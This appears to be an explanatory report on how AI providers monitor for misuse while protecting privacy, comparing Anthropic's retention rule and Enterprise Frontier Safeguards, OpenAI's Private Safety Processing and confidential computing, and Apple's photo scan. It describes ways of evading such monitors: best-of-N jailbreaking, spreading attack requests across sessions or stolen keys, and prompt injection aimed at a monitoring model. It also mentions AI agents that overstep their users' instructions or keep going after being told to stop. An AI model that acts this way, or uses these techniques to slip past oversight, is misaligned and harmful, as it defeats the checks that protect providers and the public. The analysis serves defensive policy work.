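### An attack on the summaries

The Imperial team worked from finished results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more active attacker, who plants conversations in the traffic to extract what one person told the chatbot. They attacked a local copy of Clio, using public chats and 100 invented medical conversations. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the diagnosis.

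When Claude models ran the pipeline, the attacker got the diagnosis right for 39% of targets, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. When the attacker answered only if a description revealed the disease, it answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right about all 17, which is more worrying.

Those runs mixed each target with 1,000 other chats. With 100,000, the success rate fell to 2%, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The audit, however, didn't help. Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 descriptions across four families of models that had revealed a diagnosis, and Claude's audit passed them all. More than half received the top score, typically because they contained no names or addresses and the auditing model treated age and gender as too common to matter. This reasoning fails in a case like the solvent plant, where colleagues would recognize a 34-year-old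 woman with headaches from a description that doesn't name her.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. The attacker would not know in advance when a study samples conversations or which questions it covers, and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling and pass human review. The experiment also always included the target's conversation in the sample, but most real users' conversations would not be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design, and that abusers already run automated accounts in bulk. The danger to any one user still seems small. But the audit is clearly a much weaker safeguard than its 98% score suggested, because the test behind that score measured how well the audit spots details that identify someone on their own.

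### Fixed labels

In OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had models sort conversations into categories chosen beforehand rather than write free-form descriptions. The sample held about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute, and software removed personal information before the sorting began. No researcher saw a message. Queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations.

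A fixed label can't repeat a patient's words, so it gives an attacker less to extract. But Annamalai and colleagues warn that, with as many as 333 labels in one classifier, a rare combination could still make a conversation stand out. Fixed labels also lack Clio's main advantage, since a spam operation that nobody anticipated has no category.

Automated sorting doesn't by itself make people anonymous either. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran classifiers over the conversations of heavy users of its voice mode, without human review. It then used account identifiers to match the results to those users' survey answers, so the analysis still connected what each person had said to a particular account.

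### What a mathematical guarantee would add

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ only in that one includes the employee's. A randomised system M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε is, the less the output can depend on her conversation, while δ is a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including her conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. This holds whatever the attacker already knows, and no model has to decide which details are private.

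The method is simple for a count. The employee's conversation changes the number of chats about solvents by at most one, so random noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough to hide it. But Clio publishes sentences, and there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues say this is why they rely on several imperfect layers instead.

*Urania* (2025) presents what it calls the first differentially private system for summarising conversations. It works with keywords and releases only those that several conversations share. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of it with Claude models. The attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% of the time at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Both settings are very loose. Even at ε = 25, the formal limit allows a single conversation to make a result up to 72 billion times more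 likely. The protection in this test therefore came from the noise defeating one particular attack, with hardly any guarantee against a better one.

Even at such loose settings, Urania's summaries cover fewer topics and are less useful than Clio's. Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. If the employee discussed her headaches in ten separate chats, her overall limit would loosen from ε to 10ε.

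## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and its replacement

Clio can analyse only conversations that Anthropic has stored, and its safety runs left out trusted customers with zero data retention (ZDR). In 2026 Anthropic decided that its most capable models were too dangerous to allow such a gap in monitoring. From 9 June it required prompts and answers from those models to be stored for 30 days, even for ZDR customers. Many of these customers objected. Since November, eligible customers have been able to keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems still search it for misuse.

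### The June rule

The rule covers Fable 5, Mythos 5, their 5.1 versions and any later model that Anthropic considers similarly capable. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological misuse, so Anthropic can offer it more widely. The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026).

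A ZDR customer that sent a request to Fable 5 without turning on storage got an error message. The customer could turn storage on for one workspace, a separate area within its account, and keep ZDR in the others. If it used the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the text stayed with the cloud provider.

By default, no Anthropic employee could open the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open it through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged something, and every access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter. The system deleted the text after 30 days unless it had been flagged or the law required Anthropic to keep it. These controls were stricter than a promise alone, but customers still had to trust Anthropic's own log. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive a record of who had accessed their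 data.

### Why look across requests

Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker keeps rewording a blocked request. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

But best-of-N is a rather weak reason to store text. Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers, and 300 high scores from one account would stand out even without the prompts.

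The argument is stronger for attacks in which no single request scores high. An attacker might ask for a program that lists the machines on a network, then in another session for help reading a password file, and in a third for a way to compress large folders before sending them. System administrators ask for all of these, so no single request warrants a flag. The classifier's stored results would therefore not reveal the attack, and a later check would need the text to connect the requests.

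Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes a real case of this general kind. An AI agent delegated parts of an attack on roughly 50 organisations to other agents, and kept stolen passwords and similar credentials from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The case supports looking across sessions, but it doesn't show how many days of text Anthropic needs.

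Attackers can also steal credentials from an AI provider's own customers. A company's software identifies itself to Anthropic with an API key, a secret string of characters, and anyone who steals the key can send requests in the company's name. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved such thefts. If a thief used the chemical manufacturer's key to debug a program, the request would look like any other programming question. It would stand out only because the manufacturer normally uses the key to summarise safety reports in German during office hours.

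Metadata would reveal a thief who uses a stolen key to send a burst of requests at 3 a.m. If the thief sends only a few requests during the working day, a change in what the requests are about may be the only clue. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how its software detects stolen keys or how many it could detect from metadata alone.

### Why customers objected

According to Anthropic, most of the companies it consulted accepted the security argument, and many already monitor their own staff. But they disliked having another company hold the text and having that company's employees read it.

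If Anthropic also held their data, firms had to notify all their customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Regulated firms also have to control who sees certain material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and reports on drug safety. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that the firms' own reviewers have for this material. This account comes from the company that wanted to sell them the models, but the objections are specific and easy to believe.

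In a report that Metz quotes, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)." Competitors did not follow, and in August OpenAI announced that eligible customers could have zero data retention on its most advanced models. Less than a month later, Anthropic presented its alternative, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the company as backing away after pushback from enterprises.

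The headline went a little too far, because storage remains part of the new system.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. If the chemical manufacturer moves its assistant to Fable 5.1 and signs up, it creates storage space in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, supplies an encryption key and gives the monitoring systems access. Support for Microsoft's cloud is due later.

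An employee now sends the solvent report. The usual real-time safeguards check the exchange, and the model answers. The system writes an encrypted record to the manufacturer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. The record may contain the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation.

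Monitoring software then searches the accumulated records for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. For example, an agent might exploit a software flaw to get into an internal database that nobody told it to open. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and keeps the data within its own environment.

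If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the case includes the category of harm, its status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. The manufacturer's security team can fetch the case from its storage or through an API and feed it into the software it already uses for security alerts. The team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and monitoring metadata, but its staff cannot open the transcripts.

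The four questions from the beginning show how EFS differs from the June rule.

| Question | June rule | EFS with all its privacy options |
|---|---|---|
| What does the check take in? | Full text, across requests | Full text, across requests |
| What does the check pass on? | Flags, and flagged text for review | A Safety Case to the customer, an alert and metadata to Anthropic |
| Can the provider's staff open the text? | A few approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | No |
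| Where is the text stored? | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account |

Customers have to opt in separately to using their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so a company can use EFS without having all of these protections. The beta covers only requests through the Messages API, Anthropic's main interface for developers, and excludes uploaded files, batch jobs and sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents.

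It is less clear what the customer's own staff can read. Abdullahi describes a security team that reviews the flagged transcripts, but Exame reports that the safety records are in a protected format that this team cannot read directly, so holding the encryption key does not seem to be enough. Perhaps the team is meant to look up the transcript identifiers in logs that the customer keeps separately. If so, a customer without such logs could receive an alert about text that none of its employees can read. The protected format may still be useful, because a customer that can't read the records would find it harder to remove the incriminating ones.

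On the launch page *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises customers "complete privacy" and equates this with zero data retention. That is a fair description of what Anthropic itself keeps, but it is misleading about copies held elsewhere. Under EFS, a copy of the solvent report stays in the manufacturer's account for about a month, and a court can order the manufacturer to preserve it.

In another respect, EFS may protect text better than ordinary ZDR, which makes a two-year exception for flagged text. Pogorelec reports that under EFS neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has been transferred to the customer. Her article does not mention whether the exception still applies to text that the real-time safeguards flag, so a careful customer would want a written answer.

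### How long and how often

Anthropic has said that detection needs data stored "for a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company has not argued that this means 30 days in particular. OpenAI also keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, so Anthropic may have chosen the number more out of custom than calculation.

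A longer retention period makes slow attacks easier to see. A 30-day record contains 30 suspicious requests from an attacker who sends one a day, but only four or five from an attacker who sends one a week. With any fixed period, a patient attacker can leave fewer requests in the record by spreading them out, although sending one a week would make an attack very slow.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that storing 30 days of text is useful but not essential. According to Engadget, it exempted the latest version of its Opus model from the rule. It also gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 from September until EFS was ready, so for almost twelve weeks it ran these models for them without the stored text it had called necessary. Anthropic may have considered these customers especially trustworthy, but a thief could still steal a trustworthy customer's key.

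Reports on the new system disagree slightly about the retention period. Metz gives 30 days, while *Anthropic'ten iki yeni adım*, an article on the Turkish cryptocurrency news site CoinTurk, gives a maximum of 28. The difference matters little for security, but compliance officers need an exact figure for contracts.

How often the software scans the records matters more, and Anthropic has been vague about it. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for the company's most capable models, described what Metz calls "occasional 15-minute scans". This could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. It is less likely to mean that a scan runs every 15 minutes, because "occasional" would be an odd word for 96 scans a day. The September announcement mentions only a "rolling window" of traffic, without giving its length or the interval between scans.

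The interval between scans determines how long an attack can continue before anyone hears of it, and it affects the number of false alarms. Suppose each scan of a harmless account has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. Daily scans would average one false alarm in almost three years, while scans every 15 minutes would average nearly three a month if their errors were independent. In practice, successive scans would cover much of the same text and repeat the same mistakes, so the increase would be smaller, but a security team should know how many false alarms to expect.

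### When the customer is the wrongdoer

EFS sends its alerts to the organisation whose account looks suspicious. That is the right recipient if a thief has stolen the manufacturer's key, because the security team can ask staff whether they sent the requests and has good reason to cancel the key. It is also the right recipient if an AI agent has broken into a database, because the company knows what it asked the agent to do and is probably the victim.

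A dishonest employee is harder to deal with, especially in a small firm, where the person who receives the alerts may be the one who caused them. If the company itself is building a weapon, it learns from the Safety Case that someone has noticed and which transcripts gave it away. It can then report a false alarm and rephrase its next requests.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) still allows it to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer it suspects of a violation, and the real-time safeguards continue to block dangerous answers. But Anthropic would have to decide based on the category, the number of alerts and the customer's explanation. Under the June rule, an approved reviewer could have opened the transcripts.

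A customer that ignores its alerts is easier to deal with. CoinTurk reports that Anthropic may suspend the service if the customer does not respond within seven days, and that a customer that withdraws the monitoring systems' access may lose use of the API. CoinTurk is a rather weak source, and no other source gives the deadline. If CoinTurk is right, Anthropic can put some pressure on customers without reading their content, but seven days is a long time in a cyberattack, and a customer could meet the deadline with a false answer.

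Restricting EFS to eligible organisations presumably keeps out many obvious wrongdoers. The design suits large banks with security departments that answer to regulators, and such banks helped Anthropic develop it. As the customer base widens, it becomes less safe to assume that someone honest and competent reads the alerts.

Dividing the records among customers may also weaken the search for misuse. Anthropic justified storage partly by pointing to misuse spread over several accounts. An attacker with API keys stolen from ten companies could send a tenth of the requests through each. In the announcement, Anthropic promises analysis across accounts but does not explain whether the software can compare text held by different companies under different encryption keys. If it can't, Anthropic would have to connect the requests through alerts and metadata, which would work only if each company's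 share looked suspicious enough to raise an alert.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic calls the safeguards state of the art, but neither its announcement nor the press reports on the public beta give figures for recall or false alarms. The press reports also leave out the results of private tests by Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe before the beta. This compares poorly with Constitutional Classifiers, for which Anthropic published both refusal rates and the results of thousands of hours of attacks. Those earlier figures don't show how well the new safeguards work, because detecting a campaign over weeks is a different task from scoring one exchange.

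Customers are best placed to measure false alarms, since their teams judge each case. If they report their verdicts, Anthropic can estimate precision without opening any text. If customers dismissed 180 of 200 cases, precision would appear to be 10%. But companies will judge by different standards, and a guilty one will dismiss a correct alert. An overworked team might also close cases without reviewing them carefully. Help Net Security points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself.

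Recall is much harder to measure, because Anthropic's staff cannot search the unflagged records for missed attacks, and the customer's staff apparently cannot read them directly. Anthropic has also promised not to train its classifiers on the text. This protects customers, but it means the classifiers cannot learn directly from the conversations they misclassify.

A staged attack would avoid part of the problem. With Anthropic's permission, a bank could have testers spread a harmless imitation of an attack over several accounts and weeks, then count how many attempts led to a Safety Case. An independent laboratory could repeat the test at several companies and publish the results without seeing any real customer's text.

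An auditor could check some of the privacy promises too. When a customer supplies its own encryption key for data in Claude, its cloud provider's audit log records every operation that Anthropic performs with the key. If the same holds for EFS, where customers also control the keys and audit logs, the manufacturer could see when the monitoring systems unlocked its records and work out the scanning interval. But the log does not show what happened to the text after the software unlocked it. An auditor would need evidence from inside the machine that the software passed on only the Safety Case and that no engineer could copy the text from memory. OpenAI is testing hardware meant to provide such evidence.

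## OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Private Inference

OpenAI has divided this problem between two products for businesses. Private Safety Processing searches related requests for misuse and gives OpenAI's staff a label instead of the text. Private Inference runs the model itself inside hardware meant to keep OpenAI's engineers from looking inside. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September 2026, and a small group of customers has been testing Private Inference since 25 November.

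### From stored text to a safety signal

OpenAI's older checks for zero data retention (ZDR) customers score each exchange separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, introduced software that also compares related exchanges, which requires a record of them. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

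The chemical manufacturer can keep this record on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the record on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that the manufacturer controls. In both cases, OpenAI's software analyses the text. *Pacing our model development*, an OpenAI newsletter from the same week, promises that the software then discards the text and keeps only narrowly defined signals of abuse. This implies that OpenAI's systems hold at least a temporary copy.

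If the software finds a suspicious pattern, the manufacturer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity and decides whether to act, but its staff still cannot open the text.

Such a signal contains very little information. Eight categories and four severity levels, for example, would give 32 possible signals, or five bits, which is too little to reconstruct a sentence of the solvent report. But to act on the signal, OpenAI also has to know which account it concerns. A severe cyberattack alert on a law firm's account might suggest that one of the firm's clients has been hacked.

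Customer-held keys do not necessarily prevent OpenAI's software from decrypting a customer's records. OpenAI already sells Enterprise Key Management, in which the key always stays outside OpenAI's systems, but the customer has to give OpenAI a role in its cloud account with permission to encrypt and decrypt. If Private Safety Processing uses the same arrangement, no OpenAI employee has a copy of the key, but OpenAI's software can get records decrypted until the customer withdraws permission.

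### Two harmless conversations

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what the older checks miss. As The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* recounts, someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might be preparations for a break-in.

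How much the second conversation helps identify an attacker depends on how many harmless users also ask both questions. Suppose that 100 of 10 million users are planning an attack, and that 90% of the attackers and 2% of the harmless users ask each question. Flagging everyone who asks the first question would then catch 90 attackers and about 200,000 harmless users, or one attacker in roughly 2,200 people.

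The two questions are not independent, because people who protect computer networks for a living ask both. If half of the harmless users who asked the first question also asked the second, the software would pick out 100,000 harmless people along with 81 attackers, so only about one person in 1,200 would be an attacker. If the questions were independent, only about 4,000 harmless users would ask both, and about one person in 50 would be an attacker.

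So the software would need more evidence than the fact that both topics came up. It might check whether both conversations concern the same company and whether the user works there. The full text could help with that, which is a reason to give the software more than a log of earlier scores. The software also needs a way to tell whether the same person asked both questions. If the manufacturer's assistant sends every employee's requests under one API key, questions from the IT department and a salesperson could look like one person's plan unless the manufacturer passes on separate user identifiers.

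OpenAI wants to catch other patterns, including coordinated accounts and AI agents that continue after being told to stop. The agents seem easier to catch, since the record would contain both the instruction and what the agent did next. Coordinated accounts pose the same problem as under Anthropic's system, because their records may belong to different customers. OpenAI's announcement does not address this problem.

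The system does not cover consumer plans. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that people on the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT keep their existing data settings. The exception for suspected child abuse images still applies to business customers.

### When zero retention no longer applies

In August, OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as the way to keep offering ZDR. But in its developer documentation, as of November, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after telling them in writing.

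| Arrangement | When it applies | Where OpenAI's checks find the text | Staff access to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | An approved customer sets up its own storage | Storage the customer controls | None |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI withdraws ZDR for a model | Encrypted logs on machines OpenAI manages | None, unless the law requires it |
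| Safety Retention | OpenAI withdraws ZDR to investigate or prevent severe risks | OpenAI's storage, for text its classifiers flag | Possible for flagged text |

Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", resembles the second storage option from August. OpenAI describes the logs as encrypted but does not say in the terms who holds the keys. It refers customers to an appendix of the technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for the details. OpenAI had promised that paper for September.

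OpenAI also says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. If the logs hold nothing else, OpenAI would be unlikely to find Houze's attacker in them, because neither conversation is suspicious enough to be flagged. With a random sample of 10% of requests, the chance of keeping two particular requests, one from each conversation, would be 1%. OpenAI could raise this chance by sampling whole accounts instead of single requests, but it would then store much more text from the accounts it picked.

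Safety Retention brings back human review, so OpenAI's staff could one day open a customer's flagged prompts. This might surprise a manufacturer that has read only the August announcement. Review is limited to severe risks and requires advance notice, which seems reasonable for a customer whose key has been stolen, but the notice would also warn a customer who is planning an attack.

### How confidential computing works

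Keeping the stored copy under the manufacturer's key does not protect the text while the model works on it. Confidential computing does, by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated part of the machine. The solvent report would pass through one as follows:

1. The hardware loads a program into the TEE and computes a measurement, which is a hash of the program.
2. The program generates two matching keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt data, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the TEE in readable form.
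3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and identifies the public key. This is the attestation.
4. The manufacturer's software checks the signature, using information from the chipmaker, and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
5. If both checks succeed, the software encrypts the report with the public key and sends it. Other software on OpenAI's machines handles only the encrypted version.
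6. The program decrypts the report inside the TEE and the model writes its summary. The hardware keeps the memory encrypted, so an administrator with full control of the server still cannot read it.
7. The program encrypts the summary for the manufacturer and sends it out.

If an engineer changed the program to save a copy of each prompt, the measurement would change and the fourth step would fail. The customer therefore no longer has to trust the company's claim about which program is running.

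Large models run on graphics chips, but for years TEEs existed only on ordinary processors. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Nvidia's technology now allows graphics chips to be part of the protected environment. The essay adds that AI companies have their own reason to adopt the method, because they can encrypt a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that the weights are readable only inside the TEE. Stealing them would then require breaking the same protection that guards customers' prompts.

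### Safety checks inside Private Inference

OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September as part of a package called Private Intelligence. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted and that the model runs in "attested confidential environments". OpenAI needs more of the necessary hardware before general release and has given no date for it.

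The hardware hides the text from OpenAI's staff and from the rest of OpenAI's software, but the model still sees it. The headline of Faisal's article, which describes the models as working on data "without seeing it", is therefore wrong.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical implementation, the participating customers or the price when the test began. The announcement paired Private Inference with ZDR and Private Safety Processing, so OpenAI evidently intends to keep checking for misuse, though it is less clear where the checks run.

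A check on a single exchange needs readable text or the model's activations, which exist only inside the TEE, so it has to run there or in a second TEE that receives the text in encrypted form. A probe would suit the original TEE well because it adds very little computation. A check across several days' exchanges needs access to stored records and the means to decrypt them, so it would more naturally run in a TEE of its own. If OpenAI instead ran that check on ordinary servers, the solvent report would be well protected while the model summarised it but readable on those servers when the safety software processed it later.

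Wherever the checks run, the otherwise closed system must deliberately let them send out the category and severity. The system's privacy depends on how much information can leave this way.

### "Our staff cannot see it"

The main objection to Private Safety Processing is that hiding text from staff does not hide it from the company's systems. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises this objection against both companies. A company that controls the monitoring software could change it at any time to look for something else or to keep the text it reads.

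Attestation addresses the second half of that worry fairly well. OpenAI's systems would still process the text, but only through a program whose identity the customer can check. If the program has no function for copying prompts to an engineer, engineers can't obtain them on request. OpenAI could still replace the program, but a customer who checked the program's measurement would notice and could stop sending data.

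The measurement identifies the program but does not show what it does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. Few customers could do this themselves, so most would rely on an outside auditor. Gogia seems right that verification, rather than feasibility, is the hard part of systems like OpenAI's.

Attestation also cannot rule out other copies of the text. The manufacturer can confirm that a particular program received its report, but its own assistant may also have written the report to an ordinary log before encrypting it. To rule this out, an auditor would have to trace the whole route the text takes and check regularly whether it has changed.

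OpenAI writes the detection rules. A customer would like to read them to check that the software looks for weapons and not for merger plans. But OpenAI has good reason to keep them secret, since an attacker who could read them could test requests against them until one passed. If the TEE loads the rules as data after the hardware has measured the program, OpenAI can change them without changing the measurement. Attestation would then guarantee that an approved program is running, but the customer would not know what the program is looking for.

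Updates cause problems even when the measurement covers everything. If OpenAI discovers a new kind of jailbreak, it may want to block it at once. If every customer must approve the new version, some will still be running the old one days later. If customers accept any version that OpenAI has signed, they have to trust OpenAI again. A public log of all versions is a sensible compromise, provided somebody reads it, because OpenAI could act quickly but could not hide what it had done.

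### Appeals and hardware flaws

In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives. OpenAI said customers can investigate an alert in their own systems and may share relevant information if they want to appeal. Gogia describes the customer as holding the case while the vendor holds the alert.

This would probably work for the solvent report, because the manufacturer could send OpenAI the flagged passage and explain that it concerns worker safety. A law firm might be unable to do the same because its clients' documents are privileged. If OpenAI has suspended the firm's access, sharing is voluntary only in a narrow sense, since the firm must either disclose text that it bought a private service to protect or lose the service.

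The hardware can also leak secrets. Researchers have found ways to extract them from TEEs by observing side effects such as a computation's timing or pattern of memory use. Such a flaw matters more here than in many other settings, because the company that the TEE is meant to keep out also runs the service. If someone extracted the key that signs attestations, they could make an altered program pass the manufacturer's checks as the approved one.

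*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists others that users still have to trust, including the chipmaker, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems. The essay therefore ranks the method below end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. That ranking seems fair, but the method still protects users. An employee who wanted to read the solvent report would have to break the hardware's protections or get a malicious program past the auditors, which is much harder than opening a log file.

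### An auditor in a box

A proposal called "auditor in a box" would let customers limit what the monitoring software may look for. Its premise is that the same language model software can search conversations for bioweapons or for political opinions, depending only on a description of what to flag, which customers normally cannot see.

In the proposed arrangement, the customer and the AI company first agree on and sign a plan that specifies the permitted topics and the form of the output. A TEE generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores the result, which it cannot read. To search the conversations, the company submits a query to the TEE. A language model inside the TEE compares the query with the signed plan and rejects it if it falls outside the permitted topics. Otherwise, the TEE decrypts the conversations,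 runs the search and releases only the agreed output.

The proposal calls this "ZDR-lite" because the company retains data, but only in encrypted form. The customer has to approve the scope of the search but doesn't necessarily have to see each query, so the company could keep its exact detection rules secret. This partly resolves the conflict over secret rules.

The limit on output is the strongest part of the design. A few lines of ordinary code can restrict the answer to a single bit, yes or no, and this holds even if the language model behaves unpredictably. But the limit applies to each search separately. With 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, a company could single out one possibility among about a million, so the plan also has to limit the number of questions. The limit on topics is weaker because it relies on a model's judgement. A cleverly worded query about toxic gases might also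 detect a plan to buy a company that makes them.

Appeals would also take place inside the TEE. If the software flags a customer for discussing a public figure whose name is also the internal name of a product, the customer could submit a second query, under an agreed prompt, to establish that the name refers to the product. Nobody at the AI company would have to read the conversation. The proposal is too optimistic in assuming that a wrongly flagged customer can always produce such evidence, and that the monitor can therefore be more sensitive. The evidence may be an unrecorded telephone call, and a guilty customer may be able to invent some. Each extra false alarm also takes up an innocent customer's time.

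Customers could also try to manipulate the monitor by hiding instructions to it in their own text (prompt injection). The proposal uses an openly available model so that both sides can inspect it, but this also lets an attacker practise on a private copy. One suggested defence is to choose at random among several models for each search. If a hidden instruction fooled only one of five models, it would work a fifth of the time and might be noticed the rest of the time.

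A working prototype includes an example plan in which a user uploads her own chat messages and the AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. The TEE returns the totals and withholds any group smaller than three. The public demonstration lets anyone sign in as either party and see that party's data, so it shows how the procedure works but does not protect the data. Nobody with a real interest in breaking the guarantees has tested them yet.

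Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that doesn't need trusted hardware. It lets two parties compute a result from their private data without revealing the data to each other or anyone else. In principle this works for any computation, but running a large language model this way would usually be far too slow and expensive. Simpler checks, such as comparing a file with a list, are more practical.

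## Screening data that stays encrypted: Apple's photo scan, SecureDNA and traffic analysis

Checking items against a list is simple enough that cryptography can hide the items from whoever runs the check. Apple designed such a system for photos in 2021 but dropped it before launch. SecureDNA, a free service from a Swiss foundation, screens orders for synthetic DNA this way. This approach does not work for ordinary text, which a model has to interpret. However, an eavesdropper can sometimes work out the topic of an encrypted chat from its traffic, without decrypting it.

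### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

Apple wanted to find known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Competitors scan uploaded photos on their own servers, but Apple planned to start the comparison on the phone. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) sets out the steps for each photo:

1. Software on the phone computes a fingerprint called a NeuralHash. Slightly cropping or resizing the photo, or turning it black and white, should leave the fingerprint unchanged.
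2. The phone compares the fingerprint with a scrambled list of fingerprints of known abuse images. It can neither read the list nor tell whether the photo matched.
3. The phone puts the hidden result, the fingerprint and a low-resolution copy of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo.
4. Apple's servers try to open the voucher, which has two layers of encryption. The first opens only if the photo matched. The second opens only if the account has enough matches.

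The first layer uses private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Apple's variant reveals the common items only if their number exceeds a threshold, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains. To enforce the threshold, the system splits a key into shares. Each match gives Apple one share, and too few shares reveal nothing about the key. The phone also uploads some dummy vouchers so that Apple cannot count an account's matches below the threshold.

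In a security review of the plan, Apple (2021) expected to start with a threshold of 30 images. It had compared 100 million harmless photos with the list and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times as high, and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would stay below one in a trillion. The promise looks sound if errors on different photos are independent, since an account would then need about 5.8 million photos to reach that risk. But a burst of near-identical shots could break this assumption, because NeuralHash is designed to give such pictures the same fingerprint.

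Above the threshold, Apple's servers would open the matching vouchers and check the small copies with a second, unrelated fingerprint. Employees would look at the copies and, if they confirmed abuse, close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. So the plan was content-blind for Apple's staff and servers only up to the threshold, and software on the phone would process every photo the user uploaded.

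The threshold also lowered recall. The cryptographer Benny Pinkas notes in an assessment that Apple published (*Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*) that below the threshold everything stays encrypted, even if some of the photos show abuse. The system would have missed someone with 25 known images or someone with thousands of new ones.

### Objections and withdrawal

Critics objected to what people might do with the system. Few questioned its security proofs, according to *crypto in context*, a paper on the social side of cryptography.

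One concern was that somebody could extend the list. The phone's owner cannot read it, and a fingerprint of a protest photo looks like any other. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) warned that scanning on people's own devices can fail, be evaded and be abused, and predicted strong pressure to widen such scans once they exist.

Apple had prepared several defences. It would add a fingerprint to its list only if child-safety organisations under two different governments had both submitted it. Every phone would carry the same list, and auditors could check how Apple had put it together. Apple's reviewers would also judge each matched picture for themselves, so they would reject a protest photo.

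These measures would make a secret addition difficult. They would do little against a law that openly ordered Apple to search for other material and told its reviewers what to report. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but cryptography could not enforce that promise.

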